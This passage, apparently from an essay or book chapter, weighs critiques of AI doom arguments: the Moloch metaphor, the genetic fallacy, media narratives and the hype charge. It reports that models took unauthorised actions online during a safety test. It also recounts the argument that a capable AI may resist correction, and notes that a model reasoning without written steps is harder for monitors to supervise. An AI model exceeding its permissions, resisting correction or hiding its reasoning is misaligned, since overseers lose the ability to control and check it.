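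The pressure may still be real. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the two students, without mentioning any god, that companies are unlikely to pause partly because they do not trust one another to do the same. That problem of trust exists even if the Moloch metaphor seems silly.

This treatment doesn't refute the wider argument for existential risk either. As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine, much as King Midas failed to foresee that his food would turn to gold. A system can pursue any goal better if it keeps running and gathers resources, so a capable system may resist correction. If it could also improve itself until it far surpassed humans, they might never regain control.

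Any of these steps may be wrong, but a history of apocalyptic belief cannot show which. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A critic has to examine each step, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) sets out to do this for two widely read predictions of doom from the same year.

The origin of a belief can still affect how far to trust the people who hold it. If a culture raised on stories of judgement day would have come to fear AI whether or not AI was dangerous, then the number of people who fear it, or who sign warnings about it, is weak evidence of danger. Their arguments would be no better or worse for it. The same doubt applies to optimism, since a culture that longs for a saviour might have seen one in AI regardless of what AI could do.

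Reading the warnings as a symptom can also explain why some dangers get more attention than others. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* traced the dominant stories about AI largely to science fiction and Hollywood. One, a humanities scholar, observed that the wonderful stories in books such as Tegmark's and Bostrom's make a rogue superintelligence easy to talk about, but do not make it the greatest risk. A flawed loan-screening program is a poor subject for a film and can go unnoticed for years.

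The choice of words can also shift blame. When Struckman and Kupiec write that Moloch "pulls the strings", they make a race among a few companies sound like fate, although identifiable executives decide each month whether to keep training. A critic can rightly object to this way of talking about AI and still believe that the race is dangerous.

### The hype charge after 2023

Others dismissed the warnings in 2023 as hype, arguing that nobody needed to fear a machine that only produced plausible text. That January, Alang expressed the common view that ChatGPT was "not even close to being truly intelligent", though he also thought people underappreciated it.

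Even if AI companies' talk of dangerous power was advertising, the charge of hype was wrong about what AI would soon be able to do. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

The ability to prove a theorem doesn't make a system dangerous, because a system can do that without any tendency to resist its operators. The July attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to the question of danger. So is a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Liu, that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. In both incidents, systems went beyond what people had allowed. Neither incident came anywhere near threatening humanity, but they make it harder to call loss of control pure science fiction.

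*Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) shows that someone can doubt claims about AI's abilities and still consider it dangerous. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, thought that good security practice would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was probably not artificial general intelligence. He still wanted OpenAI paused because he did not trust the company's judgement.

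He was also worried because Astra appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning, according to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Marcus quotes. People who monitor AI systems rely partly on reading that reasoning, so this gain in ability made the system harder to supervise.

More capable AI has not settled the questions about human meaning either. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not establish which kinds of thinking are worth doing for their own sake. Autocomplete suggestions like those Alang relied on become harder to refuse as AI improves.
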